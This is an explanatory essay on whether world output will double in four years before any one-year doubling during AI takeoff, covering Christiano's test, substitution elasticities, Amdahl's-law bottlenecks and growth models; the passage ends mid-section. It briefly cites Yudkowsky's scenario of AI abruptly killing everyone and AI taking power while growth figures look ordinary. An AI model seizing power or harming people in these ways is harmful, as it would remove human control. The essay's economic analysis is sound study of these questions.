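# Will the world economy double before AI-driven growth takes off, or will fast growth wait until humans are out of the loop?

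## What the doubling test says and the terms needed to follow the dispute

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Many people who expect a takeoff also expect the world economy to be growing far faster by the end of it, but they disagree about how growth will speed up. Growth could climb in stages, with several years of unprecedented boom before the pace becomes extreme. Or it could stay near its usual rate until production and research no longer need people, and then jump.

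The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the dispute measurable in a February 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". He predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling. He also predicted that an eight-year doubling would precede a two-year one. He calls a takeoff that follows this pattern "slow" and one that doesn't "fast".

Without the word "complete", almost every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles sits inside some four-year stretch in which output also at least doubles. For this reason, AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, which extends the test to any two periods where one is four times as long as the other, requires the slower doubling to end before the faster one begins.

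### Output, growth rates and doubling times

World output, also called gross world product, is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. The growth rate is the percentage by which one year's output exceeds the last, and the doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at a given growth rate. At a steady rate *g* the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*), which gives these values:

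| Growth per year | Doubling time | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | roughly the present rate |
| 9% | 8 years | slower half of the companion test |
| 19% | 4 years | slower half of the main test |
| 41% | 2 years | faster half of the companion test |
| 100% | 1 year | faster half of the main test |

The world in late 2026 belongs in the top row. In October, the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). It expects 3.4% in 2027, according to Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026). At 3.1% a year, output doubles in a little under 23 years. Growth would have to average about six times that rate for output to double in four years.

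"Explosive growth" usually means growth of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the rate of today's richest economies. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses this threshold. At 30% a year, output doubles in roughly two years and eight months. The world economy could therefore double in four years without explosive growth, and could grow explosively without ever doubling in one year. Some economists use the word differently. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) define an explosion as growth that speeds up without limit, so that income in the model becomes infinite at a finite date.

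Growth at a constant rate is exponential, and every doubling takes the same amount of time. In hyperbolic growth, the rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. For an economy whose growth only ever speeds up, the doubling test measures how long output took to double just before the first one-year doubling began. If it took four years or less, the takeoff is slow. An economy whose doublings take eight years, then four, then two, then one is therefore a slow takeoff, because output doubled in the two years before the one-year doubling. An economy that grows by 3%, 5%, 10% and 25% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth is a fast takeoff, because output rose by only 49% over the first four years, even though the annual growth rate increased about eightfold.

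AI Impacts found two past breaches of the one-to-four pattern in estimates of world output that go far back into prehistory. Output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, although it had never before doubled within a 4,000-year period. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, when farming began. Every later speed-up followed the pattern. This is weak evidence either way, because the figures for prehistory are sparse and AI Impacts marked the spreadsheet behind the check as temporarily wrong in May 2020.

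### How the test can come out

The test has three possible outcomes: the four-year doubling comes first, as Christiano predicted; the one-year doubling comes first; or a one-year doubling never happens. In the third case, the test cannot decide between the two sides because the four-year doubling has nothing to precede. That case covers very different worlds, including one where annual growth stays at 3% and one where it rises to 20% and levels off.

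Catastrophe is hard to classify under the doubling test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that superintelligent AI would arrive abruptly, debated the essay with its author in a transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, with no period of enormous measured growth. He was willing to count an AI's consumption of the solar system over a few days as the first one-year doubling, and on that basis he was confident that no four-year doubling would come before it. If that consumption doesn't count, his scenario is one in which no one-year doubling happens.

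Christiano has never been certain of his own prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, put his probability of a fast takeoff at about one third. A later reply, evidently by him, under the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raised that to 40–50%, with nearly all of the probability on worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast. If so, much of the remaining disagreement over the test's literal result is about near misses, in which growth would still be several times today's.

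Public forecasters lean weakly the same way. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) drew a forecast of 61%. Forecasters there gave 57% to the four-year version and 43% to any four-year doubling before 2050. Only 45 people had answered the eight-year question, and it is not due to resolve until the end of 2049, so these numbers are little more than opinion.

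### Why a "slow" takeoff may arrive sooner

Christiano's term "slow takeoff" is easy to misread because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff could finish in a few years. It is slow only in that the economy grows at an intermediate speed before it reaches an extreme one.

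In the essay he wrote that slow takeoff seems to mean "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner". Suppose superintelligent AI arrives in the same year in a fast-takeoff world and a slow-takeoff world. The year before, growth is still about 3% in the fast world, but weaker systems have already pushed it to 20% or 30% in the slow world, where governments, companies and armies have spent years reacting. At any date before superintelligence arrives, AI has therefore changed the slow world more.

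Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He objected that the year superintelligence arrives is in dispute, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the largest effects later, counted from the present. He is right that the comparison depends on holding the arrival date fixed, but gradual change could also bring that date forward. The LessWrong writer Raemon argued in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that AI helps to build better AI from early on in a smooth takeoff, whereas in a sharp one developers make little serious use of AI this way until near the end. The smooth path might therefore take less calendar time. Raemon proposed replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", since neither new term suggests a date.

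### Partial automation, full automation and substitution

Whether growth can pass through the intermediate speeds depends largely on what happens when machines can do only some kinds of work. Economists commonly treat production as a collection of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task by switching it from labour to capital once machines are productive enough relative to people, given what each costs. A process is partially automated when machines do some of its tasks and people do the rest. Under full automation, machines do every task, and human labour no longer limits the process.

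The gap between partial and full automation can be much greater than the count of tasks suggests. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, describes an AI that can propose scientific experiments but cannot run them, or can run them but cannot get regulatory clearance. It might do 99% of what research requires, but the remaining 1% would still hold up progress. Karnofsky also points out that full automation need not cover the whole economy to matter. Machines that designed and built better computers, solar panels, robots and space probes could set off very rapid growth in energy and materials while people still did many other jobs.

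How much the leftover tasks hold back the total depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task or input makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which producers use two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At one, more of one input can always offset a shortage of the other, but it takes ever larger amounts as the shortage worsens. When the elasticity is infinite, one input replaces the other at a constant rate.

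Take a restaurant that needs cooking and serving in equal measure, and give it a machine that cooks a hundred times as much while the waiters work at their old pace. If output follows the standard formula with equal weights, (½*C*^*r* + ½*S*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *C* is cooking, *S* is serving, σ is the elasticity and *r* = (σ − 1)/σ, total output changes as follows:

| Elasticity (σ) | Cooking rises 100-fold | Cooking becomes unlimited |
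|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no ceiling |
| unlimited | 50.5 times | no ceiling |

The row for 0.5 is not one of the three standard cases, but much of the dispute depends on values like it. When the value is below one, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of a single task leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links when their scarcity holds down total output. A human bottleneck is a task, such as serving in the restaurant example, that still needs people and so limits the output of everything that depends on it.

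Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), observes, for example, that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. The person at that desk is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, and American growth stayed at about 2% a year throughout. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones attributes this to the work still left to people. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person has to decide which matrix to invert.

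The elasticity of substitution between tasks differs from the elasticity between people and machines within a task, and people sometimes confuse the two when arguing about AI. Jones and Tonetti set the first below one, so no amount of one task can stand in for another, and treat the second as unlimited, so either a person or a machine can do a given task. An AI could therefore do some jobs exactly as well as a person while severe bottlenecks remain elsewhere.

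### Three claims that often travel together

People who doubt that the economy will double in four years before takeoff often make three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that growth will stay modest until then, that fast growth needs machines to replace nearly all human labour, and that the change will be abrupt.

Growth could stay modest for reasons unrelated to the tasks that still need humans. Yudkowsky expected regulators to hold up useful AI, and according to Astral Codex Ten, he seriously thinks the world could end before self-driving cars go on general sale. In that scenario, the technology could have raised output years earlier if regulators had allowed it.

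Fast growth could arrive gradually even if it depends on replacing nearly all human labour. In the more extreme of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, AI makes the whole economy improve the way the computer industry has. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, but it accelerates for decades before income becomes infinite around 2060.

Growth could also be abrupt while people still do much of the work. If AI substitutes perfectly for people, as the reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes, total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output equals human output. Over the four years before that, AI grows from almost nothing to half the economy. With ordinary growth in human output included, the total slightly more than doubles in those four years, so the takeoff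 is narrowly slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and total output has risen by roughly a quarter over the previous four years. This takeoff is fast, even though AI output grew at a constant rate and people still produce over 40% of total output at the end of the doubling year.

Growth can also be rapid before a fast takeoff. An economy growing at 15% a year, nearly five times the present rate, would still not double in four years.

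Four positions divide the field:

- The economy doubles first: AI that falls well short of replacing people will be valuable enough to double world output within four years before anything doubles it within one.
- Fast growth waits until humans are out of the loop: output stays near its usual path while production and research still need people, and leaps when they do not.
- AI transforms the world before output moves: AI could decide who holds power, or whether people keep any, while the growth figures still look ordinary.
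- Human bottlenecks keep the acceleration slow: the tasks left to people will restrain growth for decades, and a one-year doubling may never come.

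## The case that the economy doubles first

Christiano's argument starts from the observation that people can usually build a crude version of something before they can build a good one. He thought history strongly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. "Takeoff Speeds", parts of which Yudkowsky answers in Yudkowsky and Christiano, applies the pattern to AI. Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. It would also transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better AI would. Because it would be so valuable, investors would pay for it as soon as they could and put it to work.

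If this is right, extremely powerful AI will arrive in an economy that weaker AI has already sped up. The essay gives 50% a year as an example of the growth that merely very powerful AI might produce. Its guess is that this stage would come years, rather than months or decades, before growth of 100% a year. At 50% a year, output doubles in about 20 months, so two such years would pass the doubling test.

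### Why a slightly worse AI might already be valuable

Yudkowsky grants that every breakthrough has precursors, but he argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology has far less than 95% of the effect. Human evolution is the hardest case for Christiano. Chimpanzee brains have most of the machinery of human brains, yet chimpanzees have never built anything like an economy. If AI developed the same way, it would be of little use until one small improvement made it enormously useful, and output would barely grow before then.

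Christiano replies that natural selection favored chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, not ones that were useful. A talent for science or for designing tools would have done little to help them survive or reproduce. An ability that isn't selected for can stay undeveloped for a long time and then improve suddenly. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap when it set one up, but a company that cared about profit would have done so years earlier. AI developers care about usefulness, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements early and AI's usefulness to rise more steadily.

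He says the same about generality, the ability to keep learning in new fields. If generality is very valuable, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, and the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky finds this plausible as a claim about the technology. But the argument leaves open how long those weak systems would be in use before much stronger ones replaced them, and the doubling test is met only if that period lasts several years.

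### Why investors would build it early

Christiano argues that if a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world". The earlier developer would have made enormous profits for those six months. A rival could also have spent less money earlier to gain a smaller military advantage, and used it to seize what the later developer owned.

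The argument covers only six months, so it has to be repeated to reach the four years in the doubling test. Half the money six months earlier implies a quarter of the money a year earlier and 1/256 of it four years earlier. If the final system cost $1 trillion, its predecessor four years before would have cost about $4 billion. Whether that system and its successors could double the world economy depends on how steeply an AI's value falls as its budget shrinks. Investors' greed means someone will probably build cheaper systems if they are valuable, but it doesn't determine whether they are.

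Competition matters to Christiano because he thinks sudden jumps happen mostly in fields that have had little investment. He sees AlphaGo's leap over earlier Go software as the result of a large lab, Google's DeepMind, entering a field that individual programmers had led. An industry that had already spent trillions of dollars would have fewer easy gains left. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to reach the trillions before takeoff. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if developers went from having spent $100 billion in all of history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

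Christiano treats deployment as another gradual process. Firms are slow to adopt current AI and would adopt very powerful AI quickly, so he expects there to be systems in between that spread at an intermediate pace. He also expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. He told Yudkowsky that at some point AI will make the whole field of AI research move twice as fast, even with its bottlenecks. The next doubling of the pace might take six months, and the one after that three months. This is a runaway process, but people could see it begin. Christiano also expects that by the time machines replace the last people in an automated process, those people will be adding only modestly to its output.

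However, he thinks a hard takeoff is very likely in one case, where people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. The gradual path therefore requires people to use weaker AI roughly when it becomes useful.

### When accelerating growth passes the test

Christiano expects growth to be hyperbolic, and some algebra shows how sharply hyperbolic growth can accelerate and still pass the doubling test. Suppose output at time *t* is proportional to (*T* − *t*)^(−*a*), where *T* is the date at which the formula gives infinite output and *a* is a positive number that sets how abruptly growth speeds up. No real economy would reach infinite output, but the formula can still describe the years before *T*.

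When *u* years remain until *T*, output will double by the time *u* × 2^(−1/*a*) years remain. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−1/*a*) times as long as the one before, so the doubling just before the first one-year doubling takes 2^(1/*a*) years. That is four years or less if and only if *a* is at least 1/2.

| Value of *a* | Length of successive doublings, in years | Doubling test |
|---|---|---|
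| 2 | 2, 1.4, 1 | passes |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | passes |
| 1/2 | 16, 4, 1 | passes with nothing to spare |
| 1/3 | 64, 8, 1 | fails |

When *a* is 1, the four-year doubling begins eight years before *T* and ends four years before it. The next doubling takes two years, and the first one-year doubling begins two years before *T*. An economy now growing at 3% a year on this path would take about 17 years to double, then about 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the doublings after that, so people would have decades to notice the acceleration.

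The condition is simpler in terms of growth rates. On these paths, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 1/*a*, so the test fails only if the growth rate more than quadruples each time output doubles. The companion test, an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, has the same threshold because its first period is also four times as long as its second.

The algebra therefore shows that Christiano's prediction can fail even if growth is hyperbolic, because the prediction also requires the acceleration to stay below a particular limit.

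### What past doublings show

Economic history offers some evidence about that limit. In *Hyperbolic growth*, a short essay from about 2017, Christiano listed how long each doubling of world output had taken, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. The first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years. The next seven took roughly 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the last ending in 1975. Each doubling took at least a third as long as the one before it, and about 55% as long on average. That average corresponds to an *a* of about 1.15, well inside the passing range.

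Doubling times then stopped shrinking. On these figures, the doubling after 1975 took 20 years, and the next had already lasted more than 20 when Christiano wrote. If doubling times had kept shrinking at their earlier average rate, the formula would have reached infinite output in the early 1990s. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from around 6% to around 3.5%. The commenter thought this was unprecedented and took it as a sign that the fastest growth in history may already be behind us.

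Christiano acknowledged the slowdown but thought that "the smart money" was still on acceleration resuming. He sketched a sequence in which the economy doubles over the ten years to 2035, then over the five years to 2040, the two years to 2042 and the one year to 2043. He had little idea whether the sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. The 2025 start already looks too early, because growth would have to average about 7% a year until 2035, more than twice the forecast for 2026. The later start dates are still possible, but they rest more on his expectations about technology than on the last fifty years of output.

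It is also uncertain whether the older record is hyperbolic. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* found that the standard model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if researchers estimate one of its key parameters from more recent data. The paper also argued that the model probably overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. If so, the long run of shrinking doubling times is weaker evidence for another acceleration than it first appears.

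AI Impacts asked when output has doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many, a narrower question that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. It found two cases, which were consecutive doublings in prehistory. Output doubled in the 6,000 years to 4,000 BC and then again in only 1,000 years. The earlier case is less certain, because it requires that output had never before doubled within 24,000 years. AI Impacts estimated that output had grown by only $0.6 billion over the preceding 15,000 years, when a doubling needed $1.8 billion. At that pace, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

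The Middle Ages also came close to being an exception. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, although it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. AI Impacts didn't count this as an exception because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. World output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth may have been recovery.

The check supports Christiano less than two exceptions in 12,000 years would suggest, because both fall around the spread of farming, one of the largest changes ever in how people produce things, and a takeoff would be at least as large a change. But the figures are very uncertain. Both exceptions rely on the same estimate for 4,000 BC, and an error there could remove or exaggerate either of them. The check also isn't independent of Christiano's list, since most of its data also come from DeLong. The later centuries, where the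 evidence is better, fit Christiano's prediction, but they contain no transition as deep as the one to farming.

### Whether AI would show up in output too late

Even smooth progress in AI could have little effect on world output until shortly before takeoff. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts out tiny and grows much faster than the rest, total output hardly changes until the AI part is nearly as large as everything else. By then AI is about to become transformative. The post doesn't claim that this must happen, but says it is harder to draw a plausible curve in which AI raises output well before it becomes superintelligent.

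Christiano replies by adding the same two parts together. He had used a rougher version of this model in 2021, when he told Yudkowsky to think of *x* + *y*, with *y* growing faster than *x*. Suppose human output stays fixed at 1, AI output is *A* at the start of a year, and AI output multiplies by *r* every year. Total output doubles during the year if 1 + *rA* = 2(1 + *A*), so the first one-year doubling begins when *A* reaches 1/(*r* − 2). If *r* is 2 or less, total output never doubles within a year.

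Because growth only speeds up in this model, the four years just before that moment decide the test:

| Yearly growth factor of AI output | AI output relative to human output when the one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years | The same if human output grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 times | 2.85-fold | 3.13-fold |
| 3 | equal | 1.98-fold | 2.19-fold |
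| 4 | half | 1.50-fold | 1.67-fold |

The economy passes the test comfortably if AI output grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and clearly fails if it grows by a factor of 4. Tripling is very close to the threshold, which is about 2.97 if human output is flat and about 3.2 if human output grows by 3% a year. Faster AI growth makes the test harder to pass because the one-year doubling arrives when AI is a smaller part of the economy and has had less time to add to the total.

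The model still supports a good deal of the post's argument. If AI output triples each year and human output stays flat, total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years before the one-year doubling. The first two years together add only about 10%. Someone living through this takeoff would see two fairly ordinary years, one astonishing year and then an upheaval, even though the takeoff would be on the line between slow and fast.

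How much warning people get depends heavily on which of Christiano's two pictures is right. In 2021 he thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe. The first year of 10% growth begins nine years before the first one-year doubling on the hyperbolic path with *a* = 1, but less than three years before it in the tripling model. Both paths can count as slow under the doubling test.

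### Why Christiano became less confident

Christiano at first gave a 30% chance that the doubling test would fail, and raised it to 40–50% in the reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. The reply is undated, but in it he guesses that general AI was then earning billions of dollars a year, which suggests he wrote it around 2023. Over the same period he became more sceptical of the most abrupt scenarios, in which the world seems to "teleport" past the intermediate stages, and put them below 10%. His lower confidence therefore reflects a growing belief that the result will be close, rather than agreement with Yudkowsky's view.

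The reply also says that the output of general AI was probably growing more than threefold a year. At that rate, the adding-up model, taken literally, would predict a fast takeoff. Christiano thought several factors missing from the model would tend to make the real takeoff significantly slower.

The most important reason is complementarity, which means that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. It raises output while AI is still weak, so some of the growth comes earlier. Suppose, for example, that total output is *H* + *A* + 2√(*HA*), where *H* is what people produce alone and *A* is what AI produces alone. This is the standard substitution formula with an elasticity of 2 and no weights. If *H* is 100 and *A* is 1, total output is 121, whereas simple addition gives 101. If *H* stays flat, *A* could grow by a factor of up to about 5.6 a year without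 the takeoff counting as fast, compared with about 3 under simple addition.

That illustration is generous, because it makes even very weak AI highly useful. Christiano was confident there would be some complementarity, though he thought full automation might have big advantages of its own that would keep it low. One source is horizon length, meaning how long a task an AI can complete by itself. If AI masters short tasks well before long ones, people can hand over the short ones and keep directing the long ones. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would produce an unambiguously slow takeoff.

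The need for capital would also slow AI progress. AI research requires new computers and large experimental training runs as well as researchers, so doubling the supply of labour, human or artificial, would not double the results. Researchers also get in each other's way, so twice as many of them can't finish the same work in half the time. Christiano didn't think any of these effects was enough by itself to guarantee a slow takeoff, but they do mean that AI has to improve faster to produce a fast one.

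He was also wary of assuming that the growth rates of the time would continue. Much of that growth came from rapid increases in investment, and a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars is harder to multiply than a small one. If transformative AI comes after investment has begun to level off, AI output may be growing by less than threefold a year when the test is decided.

Takeoff could be faster, however, if AI speeds up its own development. Only a small minority of people work on AI research, but most AI systems might. Christiano imagined half of all AI output going back into AI research. AI progress could then speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, though matching total human output would take the work of billions. If AI output tripled every year, closing that thousandfold gap would take more than six years. An acceleration early in that period could push AI's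 growth far above threefold a year while AI was still a small part of the economy, which would make the takeoff fast.

High pay in AI research weakens this argument somewhat. Christiano expected AI researchers to earn at least ten times the typical wage, and perhaps a hundred times. At those wages, a million AI researchers would already account for a larger share of world output than of the world's workforce. But he doubted that prices would adjust quickly enough for AI companies to receive a large fraction of world output before AI became transformative.

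The value of each additional AI could rise as well. When he wrote, adding more AI systems to the economy brought in very little, but he expected the return eventually to at least match that from adding more people. AI's contribution to output could then accelerate even if the underlying technology improved at a constant rate. Investors anticipating those returns could also put money in faster than before, especially if transformative AI was close.

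Some of these uncertainties are more about how to measure output than about what will happen. Christiano expected a fast takeoff on some reasonable measures and a slow one on others, depending mostly on how they value AI research relative to other mental work. He thought a fast takeoff was fairly unlikely if "alien accountants" valued everything on Earth by its future benefits, because research that was about to transform the world would count as enormously valuable before it changed anything. Official statistics don't value research this way, so his prediction of a slow takeoff is more likely to hold on the alien accountants' measure than on the one forecasters are likely to use.

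He thought the biggest question was how much revenue general AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, a slow takeoff would be very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend strongly on how much one values speculative investment in AI.

Christiano didn't find the larger figure far-fetched. He thought one could reach trillions of dollars by listing enough applications, or by assuming that growth would continue at its current rate for another five to ten years. An industry that earns $3 billion and triples every year passes $700 billion after five years and $6 trillion after seven. He suspected that people who couldn't picture this were expecting transformative AI in the 2020s, while he thought the 2030s more likely. His case therefore depends on time as well as smooth progress, because an earlier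 arrival would leave fewer years for revenue to grow.

A commenter under the same post disagreed with him about complementarity and called the point decisive. The commenter cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If people remain the slow part, AI that works alongside them adds little, however capable it is. The commenter believed complementarity was low enough to ignore in practice, but would consider a slow takeoff likely if that was wrong.

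## The case that fast growth waits until humans are out of the loop

When people are the slow part of a process, speeding up the other parts soon stops helping. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccine development (Yudkowsky and Christiano). Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and bureaucracy accounts for the rest of the wait. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would get it to patients only 23 hours sooner.

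Some people expect the whole economy to behave this way. They think that as long as humans do any essential step, humans will limit the pace, however good the machines become. Once humans do none of the steps, machines can build more machines and run research at machine speed. Growth would stay modest through a long period of partial automation and then jump, so the economy would double in one year without an earlier four-year doubling.

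### Why an economy without human bottlenecks could grow so fast

A firm that doubles its profits can buy twice as many machines, but this doesn't double the number of people available to work. If machines could do all the work, the economy could expand its workforce by building more of them. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has influenced how AI developers picture the future, develops this idea in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Growth would no longer depend on the number of people, but on how quickly the machine economy could copy all its own parts. Some living things copy themselves within days, so on this reasoning a few months might be a conservative estimate of how long machines would take.

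*The Industrial Explosion* gives a slower starting pace. It estimates that with today's physical technology and full automation of mental work, robots and the factories that make them could copy themselves about once a year. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

These AI workers would also have to be cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate the maximum cost with a model in which technology never improves and the economy grows only by investing in capital and AI workers. In this model, output grows by more than 30% a year if building an AI that does one person's work costs no more than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimate the actual cost at about $15,000, based on computing prices at the time and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does.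 At that cost, the economy needs to save about 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done. The $15,000 figure assumes that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

Research could make growth faster still. In another of their models, output can be invested in better technology as well as in more machines. Growth keeps speeding up if two numbers sum to more than one. The first is the percentage by which output rises when the number of machines rises by 1%. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%, which Erdil and Besiroglu take to be about 0.32 for the United States. The first number therefore only has to exceed 0.68, and it would be 1 if doubling the machines doubled output.

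In both models, AI can replace human labour in general. If one essential task still needed people and nothing else could make up for it, the supply of people would limit growth again. Some models produce very fast growth from partial automation, but only if tasks can be substituted for one another more easily or machines do a very large share of them.

### How much the last human tasks matter

One objection is that machines have long been replacing people without any such leap. In an online exchange about what could speed up world growth, one participant guessed that machines now do over 90% of the manufacturing work that people did fifty years earlier, yet growth has come nowhere near doubling. Another replied that 90% automation raises output per worker only about tenfold, and only in manufacturing. Taking people out completely would remove that limit, leaving only the supply of resources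 to restrain machines that build machines.

A commenter under *AMA by computational neuroscientists*, a discussion of a simulated brain called Spaun, made the same argument about the whole economy. Someone else in the thread expected machines to replace human labour gradually, as they have since the Industrial Revolution, and saw no reason why the last step should be hugely important. The first commenter answered that the tasks left to people take up more and more of the economy as the others become cheap, and that removing the last of them would let growth run at the speed of computers. The commenter compared this to Amdahl's law. If a computer can split 50% of a problem among many processors, it can finish twice as fast. At 90% it can finish ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times.

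The same numbers follow from a simple model of production. Suppose every product requires many tasks in fixed proportions, and each task takes the same amount of labour. Machines take over a share *p* of the tasks at negligible cost, and the workers who used to do them move to the rest. The same workforce now covers only 1 − *p* of the tasks, so each gets 1/(1 − *p*) times as much labour as before. Machines can easily match this increase, so output rises by the same factor.

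| Share of tasks that machines do | Output compared with no automation | Doublings of output | Average growth if this takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1 | 2.3% a year |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.3 | 8.0% a year |
| 99% | 100 times | 6.6 | 16.6% a year |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 10 | 25.9% a year |

Going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies output by ten, the same factor as going from 0% to 90%. At 100%, the formula gives no limit on output, so something else, such as energy or land, would have to limit it.

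But the table is also evidence against the idea that people hold growth back until the end. When machines do 99% of the work, people are still the bottleneck, yet the economy is already a hundred times larger. Output would have doubled more than six times with people still in the loop, and growth could have stayed modest only if those doublings took a very long time.

The formula depends on displaced workers finding other work. If they don't, the remaining tasks get no extra labour and output doesn't rise. Farming is a major historical example of workers moving to other jobs. According to *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, farmers fell from 95% to 2% of the population over four centuries in countries that still grew enough to feed themselves. The share of people free to do other work rose almost twentyfold, but over four centuries that adds only about 0.7% a year to output outside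 farming, assuming output per worker there stays constant.

Fixed proportions are also the strictest possible assumption about substitution. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 instead of zero, the same reasoning implies that output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*)², so 90% automation raises it a hundredfold rather than tenfold. The gains are smaller if the cost of machines is not negligible.

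The formula explains better than the reply in the online exchange why automating manufacturing did not cause a leap in growth. If manufacturing employs a fifth of all workers, automating 90% of its tasks automates 18% of the economy's tasks. That raises total output by only 22%, or about 0.4% a year over fifty years.

However, automating all of manufacturing would raise total output by only 25% in this model, because people would still have to do everything else. Factories that built factories could make enormous quantities of goods, but if goods and other work are needed in fixed proportions, the extra goods would be worth little without more of the work that people still did. A manufacturing boom could double the world economy only if people wanted far more goods relative to services, or if machines also took over the other work.

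Shulman, in 80,000 Hours, argues much as Jones does that computers have had a weak effect because they have so far done only a small portion of the economy's tasks. He estimates that each doubling of computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by roughly 15%. He expects that figure to rise to 100% or more as computers become able to do more kinds of work. That change would be gradual, so his picture of a machine economy does not require an abrupt start.

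### Bottlenecks in research

Research may matter more than production, since faster research could remove the other bottlenecks. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* gives an example in which AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of the activities in AI research and moderately better at 40 more, but gives little help with the last 10. If those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, research can go at most a hundred times faster. Better judgement can partly compensate, because a system that chooses excellent experiments needs fewer of them.

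A hundredfold limit would still allow a century of research in a year. The main practical question is how close research gets to its limit before humans are out of the loop. That depends on how fast machines do their share of the work, which the simple formula treats as instantaneous. The full version of Amdahl's law gives a total speed-up of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is the machines' share of the work and *s* is how many times faster they do it.

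If machines do 90% of a project ten times as fast as people would, and people do the rest, the project goes 5.3 times as fast. Having machines do the rest too raises that to 10 times, so removing the last people less than doubles the speed. If machines are a thousand times as fast as people, handing them the last 10% raises the project's speed from 9.9 times to 1,000 times, a jump of about a hundredfold. The case for a late leap therefore depends on machines already being far faster than people at most of the work while still being unable to do some essential part of it.

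That combination is quite possible, since a language model can write a page in seconds and still have no way to run a six-month clinical trial. But some delays don't come from people. A cell culture, for example, grows no faster when a machine monitors it. Karnofsky warns that scientific progress might have to wait for real-world experiments even if AI could do everything that human researchers do.

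### Hanson's model and Karnofsky's admission

The economist Robin Hanson modelled the transition to AI in a 2001 paper, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise. At first AI is expensive, so firms use it only for the jobs where its advantage over people is greatest. As it gets cheaper, it takes over more jobs and eventually does most of them. Output grows by a familiar 4.3% a year until machines are in wide use, then at about the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson took to be 40% a year.

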